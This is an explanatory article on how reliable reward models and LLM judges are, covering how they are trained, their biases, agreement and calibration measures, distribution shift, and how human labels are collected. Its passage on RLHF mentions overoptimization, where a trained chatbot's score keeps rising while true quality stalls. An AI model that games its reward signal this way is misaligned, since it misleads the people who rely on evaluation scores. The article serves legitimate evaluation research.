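# How reliable reward models and LLM judges are, and how to find their errors on new or rarely checked cases

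## What reward models and LLM judges do, and what reliable means

Reward models and LLM judges are AI models that evaluate the output of other AI models. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher the more people would like the answer. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind ChatGPT, that follows written marking instructions and returns a verdict in words or grades. The term *learned evaluator* covers both.

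Reward models and LLM judges exist because human judgement is slow and expensive. A company can pay people to read its chatbot's answers, but they will get through a few thousand while the chatbot writes millions. A simple program can grade some tasks by running the code or comparing a number with the answer key. No such program exists for most of what people ask of a chatbot, such as explaining a contract or calming a customer down, so a reward model or LLM judge grades those answers instead. It makes mistakes, and anyone who relies on its verdicts needs some idea of how often and on what kinds of answers.

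### How a reward model learns from comparisons

To train a reward model, a developer first collects many comparisons, in each of which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method. The developer takes an existing language model and adds a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, the reward r. Training then adjusts both the model and the added layer until the answers people picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

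The link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as A pulls ahead. The *loss*, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual pick:

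loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

Suppose a customer asks how to return a faulty kettle. Answer A gives the steps and the deadline. Answer B contains a long apology and omits the deadline. A person picks A. The half-trained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, a difference of 0.8, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69%, that a person prefers A. The loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37. If the person had picked B, it would have been −log 0.31, about 1.17. Training widens the gap in favour of A, and the strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the rejected answer, which is 0.31 here and would have been 0.69 if the person had picked B. Once the gap reaches 2.0, the probability is 88%, the loss is 0.13, and training on the pair barely changes the model.

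Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Training compares answers to the same question, so the model could also add a different constant for every question without changing its loss, which is why a score of 7.3 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It concludes that developers should test a reward model on comparisons kept out of training, check whether its probabilities match how often it is right, and examine what happens downstream, instead of reading its raw score as a measure of worth.

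Turning people's preferences into scores loses information. The label records which answer the rater preferred but not why, so the score reflects whatever raters responded to, including length and tone. The label usually also omits how strong the preference was. According to Lambert, Meta added a term for preference strength to the loss for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk. Some patterns of preference can't be represented on a single scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from this limit.

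Work on mathematics and reasoning uses two variants of the standard reward model. An outcome reward model learns from individual solutions marked right or wrong, rather than from pairs, and estimates whether a solution will end in the correct answer. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning.

### How people set up an LLM judge

An LLM judge needs no training of its own. Someone gives it instructions and the material to judge, then reads its verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named this approach "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and published prompts for three formats.

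In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers. The prompt lists criteria (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail) and instructs the judge to ignore the answers' order and length, give a short explanation, and then output A, B, or C for a tie. Even with the instruction to ignore order, GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65% of the time when researchers swapped two very similar answers, and it was the most consistent of the three judges they tested.

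In single-answer grading, the judge rates one answer from 1 to 10 instead of comparing two. This takes far fewer judgments when there are many chatbots to evaluate. Ten chatbots need only ten grades per question, while comparing every pair would take 45 judgments. Zheng and colleagues note that single grades can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to the prompt for the judge to check answers against.

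A rubric breaks the verdict into separate criteria. Lambert reproduces one for a request by a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. It has five "hard rules" and five "principles". One hard rule requires exactly five distinct artifacts, which anyone can count, but another requires the response to convey intrigue and mystery, so even a "hard" rule can still depend on the judge's opinion.

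A judge can contradict itself when it scores answers separately and when it compares them side by side. In their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out that a judge may give A a 5 and B a 4 but still not consistently pick A in a direct comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers both ways. The average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges kept naming winners, because a forced choice produces a winner even when the answers are nearly equal.

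### What people use them for

The highest-stakes use of reward models and LLM judges is as a training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. If the evaluator wrongly gives high scores to some kinds of answers, training can make those more likely too. Past some point, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

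Best-of-N sampling uses an evaluator to choose among a chatbot's answers without changing the chatbot. The chatbot writes, say, sixteen answers to one question, the evaluator scores them, and the user sees the top one. Researchers also use judges to grade benchmarks whose questions have no answer key. The best-known is MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions built by Zheng's team. Companies use judges to monitor live products, either by flagging bad answers or by reporting a monthly quality figure. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point to hundreds of documented deployments in production.

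The harm an error does depends on how the scores are used. Selecting among answers to one question only requires ranking them correctly, so it doesn't matter if a reward model's scores for that question are all shifted by an arbitrary constant. A monitor with a fixed pass mark compares answers to different questions, so shifts that vary between questions can make its decisions badly wrong. A benchmark with hundreds of questions will average out random mistakes, but not a consistent bias toward one competitor's style.

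### Four properties that go by the name of reliability

People say "reliable" for at least four different things, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

The easiest kind of reliability to measure is whether the evaluator repeats its verdicts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a judge can read the same pair of answers twice and name different winners. Yagubyan ran each pair 50 times per judge and found that on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority verdict, rising to 56% on the worst question. The trials also shuffled which answer came first, so some of this disagreement may come from order rather than chance. Measuring repeatability requires no human labels, but a repeatable verdict proves little. Norman and colleagues give the extreme example of a judge that always picks the first answer and so repeats itself perfectly.

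*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gives a real example of a judge that is consistent but agrees poorly with people. Nine people and two small open models scored 300 answers by a very weak chatbot. One of the models, Llama-3-8B, gave an answer the same mark out of 100 on all three tries in 97.3% of cases, but its marks had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no relation. Both models are weak judges by 2026 standards, so 0.275 shouldn't be taken as typical, but the result shows that high consistency doesn't guarantee agreement with people.

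Most validation studies report how often a judge agrees with people. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with expert raters on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Raw percentages like these include agreement by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for. Agreement among several LLM judges does not show that they agree with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, compared three LLM judges with three human annotators. The judges agreed with one another far more than the annotators did, but their agreement reflected a pattern common to the models rather than the human assessment.

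A judge can be consistent and agree with human raters and still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 judged two chatbots' answers to a problem about the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 called $295 correct and, in its explanation, added 100, 90 and 90 to get 295. The total is 280, which GPT-4 found when the researchers posed the question without the two answers. A hurried human rater might also have picked $295, and the agreement statistics would then have recorded a success. The difference between agreement and correctness matters when choosing a judge. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth when the labels recorded expert preference and twentieth when they recorded objective correctness.

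The last property is *calibration*, which means that an evaluator's stated confidence matches its accuracy. About 90% of the verdicts it gives at 90% confidence should be right. A reward model produces this confidence through the Bradley–Terry formula, and a judge can write it next to its verdict. Many reliability studies don't measure calibration. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists it among the things that its own measures of accuracy, agreement and bias leave out. An evaluator can also be perfectly calibrated but useless, for example if it tosses a coin on every pair and reports 50% confidence.

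### Error rates, and an example to carry through

In an invented example, a company's chatbot answers 100,000 support questions a month, and an LLM judge passes or fails each answer. Half of the answers are good. The judge passes 90% of the good ones and fails 70% of the bad ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Truly bad | 15,000 | 35,000 | 50,000 |
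| Total | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly good outputs that the evaluator passes, here 90%. *Specificity* is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails, here 70%. (Anyone who treats the bad answer as the thing to detect will swap the two words, so it pays to look at the definitions before comparing figures.)

The judge is right 80% of the time. It passes 60% of the answers when only 50% are good, and a quarter of those it passes are bad. All of these figures depend on the share of the chatbot's answers that are good, as well as on the judge. If the chatbot improved until 90% of its answers were good, the same judge with the same error rates would be right 88% of the time, even though the judge itself had not improved. Its sensitivity and specificity would stay the same, provided that the good and bad answers were still the same sorts of answer, so these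 two measures describe a judge better than its accuracy does.

The company knows the two rates roughly because people check 1,000 randomly chosen answers a month. Their verdicts are called *human labels*. These can also be wrong, but assume for now that they are correct. About 500 of the checked answers will be good and 500 bad, which is enough to estimate the 90% rate to within about three percentage points and the 70% rate to within about four.

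Now suppose the company launches a new product, and 500 of the month's 100,000 answers are about it. The judge rejects only 50% of the bad answers about this product, instead of its usual 70%, and nobody knows this yet. If half of the 500 answers are bad, the judge passes 125 bad answers instead of the usual 75. Those 50 extra mistakes barely change the overall figures. The random check will pick up about five answers about the new product, two or three of them bad, which is too few to tell whether the judge rejects 70% of bad answers or 50%.

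### New cases and unchecked cases

The new product is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases used to build or test the evaluator and the cases it now judges. A *novel case* differs from those earlier cases in its question, its answer, or the model that wrote the answer. If the company replaced its chatbot, every answer would be novel in the last of these ways, even if customers kept asking the same questions.

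Rarely checked cases aren't necessarily new. People read 1,000 of the 100,000 answers each month, and nearly all of the 99,000 they don't read are about familiar problems, such as late parcels and lost passwords. The random sample is a good guide to the unread answers as a group, but a poor guide to any small category of them, familiar or not. For example, refunds on a discontinued model might have featured heavily when the company first tested its judge, but if they now come up only forty times a month, in most months no one will check any of them.

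People can check a new case right away. If the company had someone read two hundred answers about the new product in its first week, it would know more about the judge's errors on that product than on those refunds. But it can't use the monthly check to assume that the 70% applies to the new product, because hardly any of the answers behind that figure were about it.

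## Deciding whether a task can support a reliable evaluator

The company with the new product can check how well its judge scores answers about that product by paying people to read more of them, because someone who knows the product can tell a good answer from a bad one. For some tasks, nobody can tell, or nobody can tell until years later. The text may not contain enough information to judge the answer, or the consequences may arrive so late that no one connects them with the answer. An evaluator for such a task will still produce scores, and they will look the same as reliable ones.

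Psychologists first met this problem in human experts. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes when a professional's intuition should be trusted. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgement failed, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition often succeeded. They expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed.

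### When expert intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that what the expert can observe is a good guide to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and unambiguous feedback, to learn those regularities. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive, because infections produce early signs and the nurses have seen many sick infants. Stock pickers get plenty of practice but have little regularity to learn from, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where good players lose many hands but their skill shows over time.

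An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgments are reliable. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would do well. His assessments had almost no value in predicting their results at the training school, but he still felt certain after learning this.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about expertise because they had studied different tasks. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in static fields such as physics. His review found skill among livestock judges, astronomers and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. The tasks that experts did well tended to have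 predictable outcomes, good feedback and subject matter that doesn't change. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions like these.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be expert at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think most professionals have it.

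Feedback can also mislead people. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments wicked when this happens, and kind when feedback is accurate and corrects mistakes. Kahneman and Klein retell his example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

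### How much of this applies to a learned evaluator

The evidence for these conditions comes from people, but reward models need regularity too, because no evaluator can distinguish cases that look identical to it. Suppose a reassuring reply helps 60% of the people who might receive it and harms the other 40%, and the evaluator sees only the reply. Its best policy is to call the reply helpful every time, which is right 60% of the time. A bigger model or a million more labels wouldn't raise that figure, but information about the recipient might.

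Regularities also have to last. If the support company cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, an answer that says "you have 30 days" becomes wrong, but a reward model trained on last year's comparisons would still score it highly. Kahneman and Klein argue that replacing human judgement with an algorithm requires, among other things, a measurable criterion, a body of similar cases and a low chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. These requirements fit learned evaluators better than the conditions for intuition do, because an evaluator is an algorithm.

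The feedback condition is partly an analogy, because people learn on the job, while most evaluators stop learning when training ends and will keep repeating a mistake until somebody intervenes. It is an open question whether a language model needs feedback on a particular task to become good at it. But its owner needs feedback to find out whether it is good, however it acquired the skill.

Most of the feedback evaluators get is opinion. A rater makes a choice within minutes, and nobody finds out what happened to the customer. Customers' own ratings can make things worse, because in a wicked environment even quick, unambiguous feedback can be misleading. Suppose the chatbot politely but wrongly tells a customer that she has 30 days to return a kettle, and she clicks the thumbs-up button. Three weeks later the shop refuses the return, but her thumbs-up is already in the training data.

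A noisy task can still support a useful evaluator. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgements with mechanical ones, such as statistical formulas. The mechanical judgements were better in 63 studies and the clinicians' in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the advantage came from consistency, because people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

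One of the older experiments they describe closely resembles the training of a reward model. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality tests, then fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's verdicts. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A model trained only on human judgments can therefore be more accurate than the humans if their errors are mostly random, but it will copy any error they make consistently. Goldberg's models also used only eleven test scores, whereas a reward model processes free text and can learn irrelevant preferences, such as favoring long answers. LLM judges are also less consistent than a simple statistical model, since they sometimes contradict themselves, as Yagubyan's trials showed.

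### Four tasks, from a proof to a research plan

Checking whether a short proof is valid is close to an ideal task for an evaluator. Everything needed to judge validity is on the page, and the rules of logic stay the same. If the evaluator accepts a bad proof, a mathematician can quickly point to the faulty step. If the author writes the proof in a formal language, a program can check every line. A reliable evaluator is therefore possible, though each model still has to be tested. This applies only to validity, since mathematicians can disagree for decades about whether a theorem was worth proving.

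Running code against tests gives feedback in seconds, so nobody needs a learned evaluator for anything the tests cover. People want one for what the tests leave out: unusual inputs, security holes, and whether the next programmer will understand the code. Feedback on these is slow and patchy. Confusing code may cause no trouble until someone has to change it, and a security hole may stay hidden until someone exploits it. Grading code is therefore at least two tasks, like the auditor's work on receivables and on fraud, and a judge's record on one is weak evidence of how well it will do on the other.

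Advice to a person in distress meets neither condition well. An evaluator can recognize some bad replies from the text alone, such as one that tells a suicidal person what dose would be lethal. In less clear cases, the quality of a reply depends heavily on the reader's age, history and support at home, which the evaluator usually can't see. The outcome takes months or years to appear, and the chatbot's operator seldom learns of it. The operator can see the user's reaction immediately, but a person may warmly thank a chatbot for reassurance that delays treatment they need.

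Anyone can use calculation to find some flaws in a research plan, such as a sample too small to detect the expected effect. Intuition is unreliable even for these flaws. In a 1971 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked sophisticated statisticians, including two textbook authors, about sample sizes, and the statisticians' intuitive answers broke rules they knew well. The remedy was to do the calculation, which doesn't require a learned evaluator.

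It is much harder to judge whether the plan's central idea will work. Kahneman and Klein regard long-term political forecasting as practically impossible, because in Philip Tetlock's long study the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Research is probably more predictable than politics, at least when a team applies a familiar method to a familiar problem. But the most interesting plans are unlike earlier ones, so an evaluator has few similar cases to learn from. Results take years and come only from funded plans, so an evaluator that helps choose among plans will rarely be corrected when it rejects a good one.

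### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how much experts agree about advice to people in distress. They wrote messages from imaginary users that varied in severity and directness and covered ten risks, from encouraging suicidal thoughts to punishing behaviour linked to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of these messages, giving 360 answers in total. After a 90-minute practice session, three certified psychiatrists independently rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist.

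The main measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or noise. By convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and 0.67 is a common minimum.

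| Quality | ICC, single rater | ICC, average of three raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
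| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

These ICCs are poor. An ICC falls when the answers are similar in quality, because there is little real difference to agree about, and most of these answers were rated well on harm. The low ICCs therefore don't mean that the psychiatrists made opposite judgments about safety, and their ratings typically differed from the average of the three by about half a point. But they couldn't agree on which answers were better, and a reward model has to learn to rank answers.

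Jafari and colleagues' figures give only modest support to a finding they stress, that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous subjects. The average deviation was 0.598 points for suicidal thoughts, 0.602 for hallucinations and 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically detectable but amounts to about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

They claim that the disagreement came from different clinical philosophies rather than noise. The best evidence is the ratings for boundaries and disclaimers, which follow a pattern that random rating wouldn't produce. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Of the 170 answers that Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave 163 a 2. In the interviews, C reported giving high marks only to answers that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't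 claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

The claim is weaker for the other seven qualities. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so we don't know how consistent each one was and can't tell how much of their disagreement was noise. They explained their ratings only afterward, and Kahneman and Klein warn researchers not to expect people to describe accurately why they made their decisions. Jafari and colleagues also seem to have misread C's high scores on the two harm scales as a sign that C saw more danger than the others did. On the rubric they print, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C rated the answers as safer than the other two psychiatrists did.

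The rubric may have caused some of the disagreement over boundaries. A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed, while a 2 is for answers that have no disclaimer and stray into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. If the researchers had asked separately whether the answer identified itself as an AI and whether it recommended professional help, the three raters would probably have agreed far more often. They might still have disagreed about whether a disclaimer should be compulsory, which is a policy decision that someone has to make before an evaluator can apply it.

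### What an evaluator could learn from such ratings

An evaluator could learn to imitate one psychiatrist. This is easy for Rater C on boundaries, because a program that always prints "2" will agree with C on 92% of answers. But that program will be useless because it gives good and bad answers the same score.

An evaluator could instead predict the average opinion of a panel. The ICC of an average over k raters is k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC). For all eight qualities pooled, the single-rater ICC was 0.269, which gives 0.525 for three raters. Passing 0.75, which is conventionally considered excellent, would take nine raters for the pooled qualities and 32 for boundaries alone. These figures assume that the three psychiatrists were typical of the profession, which is a strong assumption for such a small sample. Jafari and colleagues correctly object that an average matches no psychiatrist's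 actual standard. A company may still want to know what psychiatrists on average think of its chatbot, but it has to describe the score that way and not as a measure of whether the advice helps people. The study couldn't measure that, because the researchers invented the users and nobody received any advice.

The safest targets for an evaluator are features that raters can point to in the text, such as a crisis line or a disclaimer. An evaluator might also learn to predict where experts will disagree. Jafari and colleagues recommend human review when disagreement is strong, which seems a better use of their data than training on the averages.

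Experts agree more when someone has settled the standard in advance. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI interviews senior experts, turns their reasoning into written standards, and builds LLM judges to apply them. On AI answers about the news, two experts reached alphas of 0.83 and 0.69 for the quality of the sources and 0.72 for neutrality. This high agreement is partly a product of the process, because the company revised the standards wherever raters kept disagreeing and settled the most stubborn disputes by majority vote. It shows that people and judges can apply the standards consistently, but not whether the standards pick out accurate journalism.

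Goldfarb and colleagues also cite Kahneman and Klein to argue that expert judgement may be trustworthy in fields such as medicine and intelligence analysis, but Shanteau lists intelligence analysts among the poor performers. Perhaps analysts' judgement is trustworthy on some tasks and not on others, but someone would have to show which tasks those are.

### Can pretraining replace feedback?

A language model used as a judge has already been trained on a great deal of text, including textbooks, case reports and arguments about what went wrong. It may have learned from them the regularities that a nurse learns over years on a ward. If so, requiring every evaluator to learn from feedback on its own task would be too strict.

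People can also learn from feedback that others have received. Researchers questioned experienced neonatal nurses about particular infants, worked out which signs of infection they had noticed, and built a course that taught the signs to new nurses. But some of the signs had never appeared in the medical or nursing literature, so a model that had read every publication up to that point would have missed them. A few of the signs were the opposite of those in adults, and if the model had generalised from adult patients, it would have reached the opposite of the right conclusion about some infants.

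Pretraining can therefore substitute for feedback when someone received the feedback and wrote down what they learned. It helps little on questions where nobody has followed up the outcomes. The evaluator's owner also still can't tell from fluent verdicts whether the model has learned the right patterns, because a model that has learned plausible but wrong ones also gives fluent verdicts.

Goldfarb and colleagues report that their expert-calibrated judges did much better than uncalibrated frontier models on every measure of source quality. This is weak evidence against relying on pretraining alone, because the experts who supplied the correct answers were applying the company's own standards.

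### Is checking easier than producing?

A more hopeful argument is that an evaluator doesn't need to be as good as the model it judges, because recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. RLHF grew out of this idea. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. Kahneman and Klein describe a word test that asks for one word associated with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people think of "sky", but almost everyone accepts it when they hear it. Similarly, weaker chess grandmasters could follow moves by Fischer and Kasparov that they wouldn't have found themselves.

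In all these examples, a short check can show whether an answer is right. Advice to a distressed person has no such check and is harder to evaluate than to write. Any fluent writer can produce a sympathetic reply in two minutes, but finding out whether it helped could take a year. The psychiatrists read the same 360 answers and disagreed about which were good. Research plans are also harder to check than to write, because running the experiment takes far longer than writing the plan.

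Even when a check is easy, the judge may not do it. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of the students at top American universities, and up to 90% elsewhere, said the ball costs 10 cents, though adding up the prices would have shown that this is wrong (the total would be $1.20). GPT-4 made a similar mistake with the book prices in Zheng and colleagues' example. It endorsed a wrong total even though it could calculate the right one when it worked alone, so seeing the wrong answer seems to have made the task harder.

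Omissions are also hard to detect. To detect that a customer support answer leaves out the return deadline, a judge needs the information that a deadline exists, so it needs much of the knowledge required to write the answer. The argument that checking is easier than producing an answer therefore supports using evaluators for proofs, puzzles and factual claims with an available source. For most other tasks, separate evidence is needed that checking is easier.

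### Questions to ask before building anything

1. What event would show that a verdict was wrong? If a shop refuses a return that the chatbot had promised, the answer was bad. If nobody can name such an event, the evaluator will measure someone's opinion, and its owner should decide whose.

2. Can experts judge the task from what the evaluator will see? Three of them could rate fifty answers separately and rate the same fifty again a month later. Experts who contradict themselves are probably guessing. If each is steady but they contradict one another, they are applying different standards, and more labels won't settle which one is right.

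3. How long do outcomes take to arrive, and which cases never produce one? The support company hears from customers whose returns fail, but not from those who read a bad answer and gave up.

4. Which parts of the task could a program or a plain yes-or-no question settle? Taking these out leaves a smaller task for the evaluator, and often a harder one, which deserves its own accuracy figure.

5. What will change within a year? Prices, policies and the chatbot itself are obvious candidates. If nobody has budgeted for fresh labels after each change, the evaluator's reported accuracy will slowly become a historical fact.

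6. What will people do with the verdict? An evaluator that is right 60% of the time may be worth having if it only chooses which of two decent answers a customer sees. It would be reckless to let the same evaluator decide whether a suicidal user reaches a human being.

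## Collecting human labels to train and test the evaluator

Training a reward model requires thousands of labels, which are people's verdicts on a chatbot's answers. You can use an LLM judge without any labels, but you need some to measure how often it is right. A wrong label in that test makes a correct judgment count as an error, or a judgment with the same mistake count as correct.

### Who labels

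Labeling errors have different causes, such as carelessness and missing knowledge, and each needs its own remedy. Suppose the support company has cut its return period to 14 days, but the chatbot still tells a customer she has 30. One rater skims the answer and passes it without noticing the number. Another reads carefully but passes it because nobody told him about the new policy. A second reader will usually catch the careless mistake, but more raters who don't know the policy will make the same mistake as the uninformed rater. The company has to show them the policy or hire someone who knows it.

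Suppose the chatbot gives the right deadline in one curt sentence, and two careful, well-informed raters disagree about whether that is good enough. The company never told them how much politeness matters, so neither has made a mistake.

The company can find out which problem it has by sending disputed answers back to the raters. A rater who changes her verdict on a second reading was probably careless the first time, and one who changes it after reading the policy lacked the knowledge. If both raters keep their verdicts and can explain them, the question has more than one defensible answer, as it did for the psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers.

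Even careless mistakes can follow a pattern. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, instructions and interface design among the things that change people's judgements, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch raters whose standards drift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that one person's labels shift with their condition as they work. This is still a hypothesis, but shuffling the cases is an easy precaution. If raters always mark the new chatbot's answers at the end of the day, any effect of tiredness will look like a difference between chatbots.

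Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely between public preference datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the rate at 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. If 48% of SHP's labels were mistakes, they would be barely more accurate than coin tosses, so the estimate probably counts a lot of legitimate disagreement as error. The paper also argues that label noise is concentrated in complex or ambiguous prompts, where people have the most reason to disagree.

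In robotics, researchers can compare people's choices with a programmed measure of success. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) does this for two datasets from a simulated task with a pen, and finds that people's choices contradicted the measure in 60% and 55% of comparisons. Random choices would contradict it about 50% of the time, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The raters may have used different criteria from the measure.

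### What to ask them

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two ways a question can lack a single right answer. It can be ambiguous, because the rater doesn't have enough context to know what the speaker meant, or vague, because it depends on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses *rating indeterminacy* for cases where a rater may consider more than one rating reasonable. Most studies make raters pick only one, which can put the wrong judge at the top of a ranking.

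Suppose the company asks whether a curt reply is rude and allows only yes or no. The raters think either answer is defensible, but choose no when forced to pick one. Judge A also rates both answers as defensible, but picks yes when forced. Judge B rates only no as defensible. On the forced question, Judge B agrees with the raters and Judge A doesn't, even though Judge A matches them on which answers are defensible. If the company wants to hold back any reply that a reasonable person could find rude, it needs Judge A, but Judge B scores higher on agreement.

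Guerdan and colleagues use *response set* to mean all the answers a rater considers reasonable. Forced choices don't reveal this set. If 70% of raters say a reply isn't rude, all of those raters might also have accepted "rude", or none of them might have.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as rating relevance or toxicity. They picked the best judge by various agreement measures, then measured how well it filtered content or estimated how common a property was. Judges picked by standard forced-choice methods did as much as 31% worse than judges picked using response sets. But the datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how these related to people's response sets. They tried a range of assumptions based on the judges' own behaviour. A loss as large as 31% is therefore possible, but the researchers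 didn't measure one with real human response sets.

The mechanism is well supported, at least for the models. For judges rating the fluency of summaries, Guerdan and colleagues estimated the chance that a judge that chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. The estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across judges. In an earlier version of the paper, they applied the same idea to ratings of online comments. When they assumed that 5% of the "not toxic or hard to say" ratings came from people who would also have accepted "toxic", the estimated share of toxic comments doubled.

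The easiest remedy is to add a "maybe" option, or a "tie" option for comparisons, with a clear instruction about when to use it. If that isn't possible, raters can tick every answer they consider reasonable, which takes them more effort. A company that already has thousands of forced choices can still use them. In the experiments, about 100 cases rated both ways, by forced choice and by ticking every reasonable answer, were enough to choose judges almost as well as full response sets did.

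Raters who compare two answers can also report how much better the winner is. These graded labels give more information than the choice of winner alone, but *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) points out that they can be wrong by varying degrees. For example, a rater may choose the right winner but rate a slight advantage as a large one.

### Which cases they see

To test its judge, the company should label a random sample of the answers the judge will score in practice, plus extra examples of any kind of answer it is worried about. Choosing data to train a reward model takes more care, because the model can learn incidental patterns in how the dataset was built.

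*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) studies two datasets of conversations in which users chose among chatbot answers. In PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries rated answers from 1 to 100. The answers to each opening message came from a pool of 21 chatbots. In the part of Community Alignment that the paper uses, about 770 people in India and the United States chose the best of four answers, all written by the same model. PRISM supplied about 58,000 pairs of answers and Community Alignment 137,000.

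The researchers trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each dataset, so that each pair was used to train 20 models and left out for the other five. For each pair, they compared the average probability that the two groups of models gave to the person's actual pick. For example, an average of 0.95 for the models trained on the pair and 0.93 for the others would mean that the models had learned something general. If the others averaged 0.40 instead, it would mean that the models trained on the pair had memorized it. The difference between the two averages, 0.55 in the second case, is called *counterfactual memorization*. They held out all of a user's choices together, so that a model couldn't learn someone's tastes from one conversation and use them to predict choices in another.

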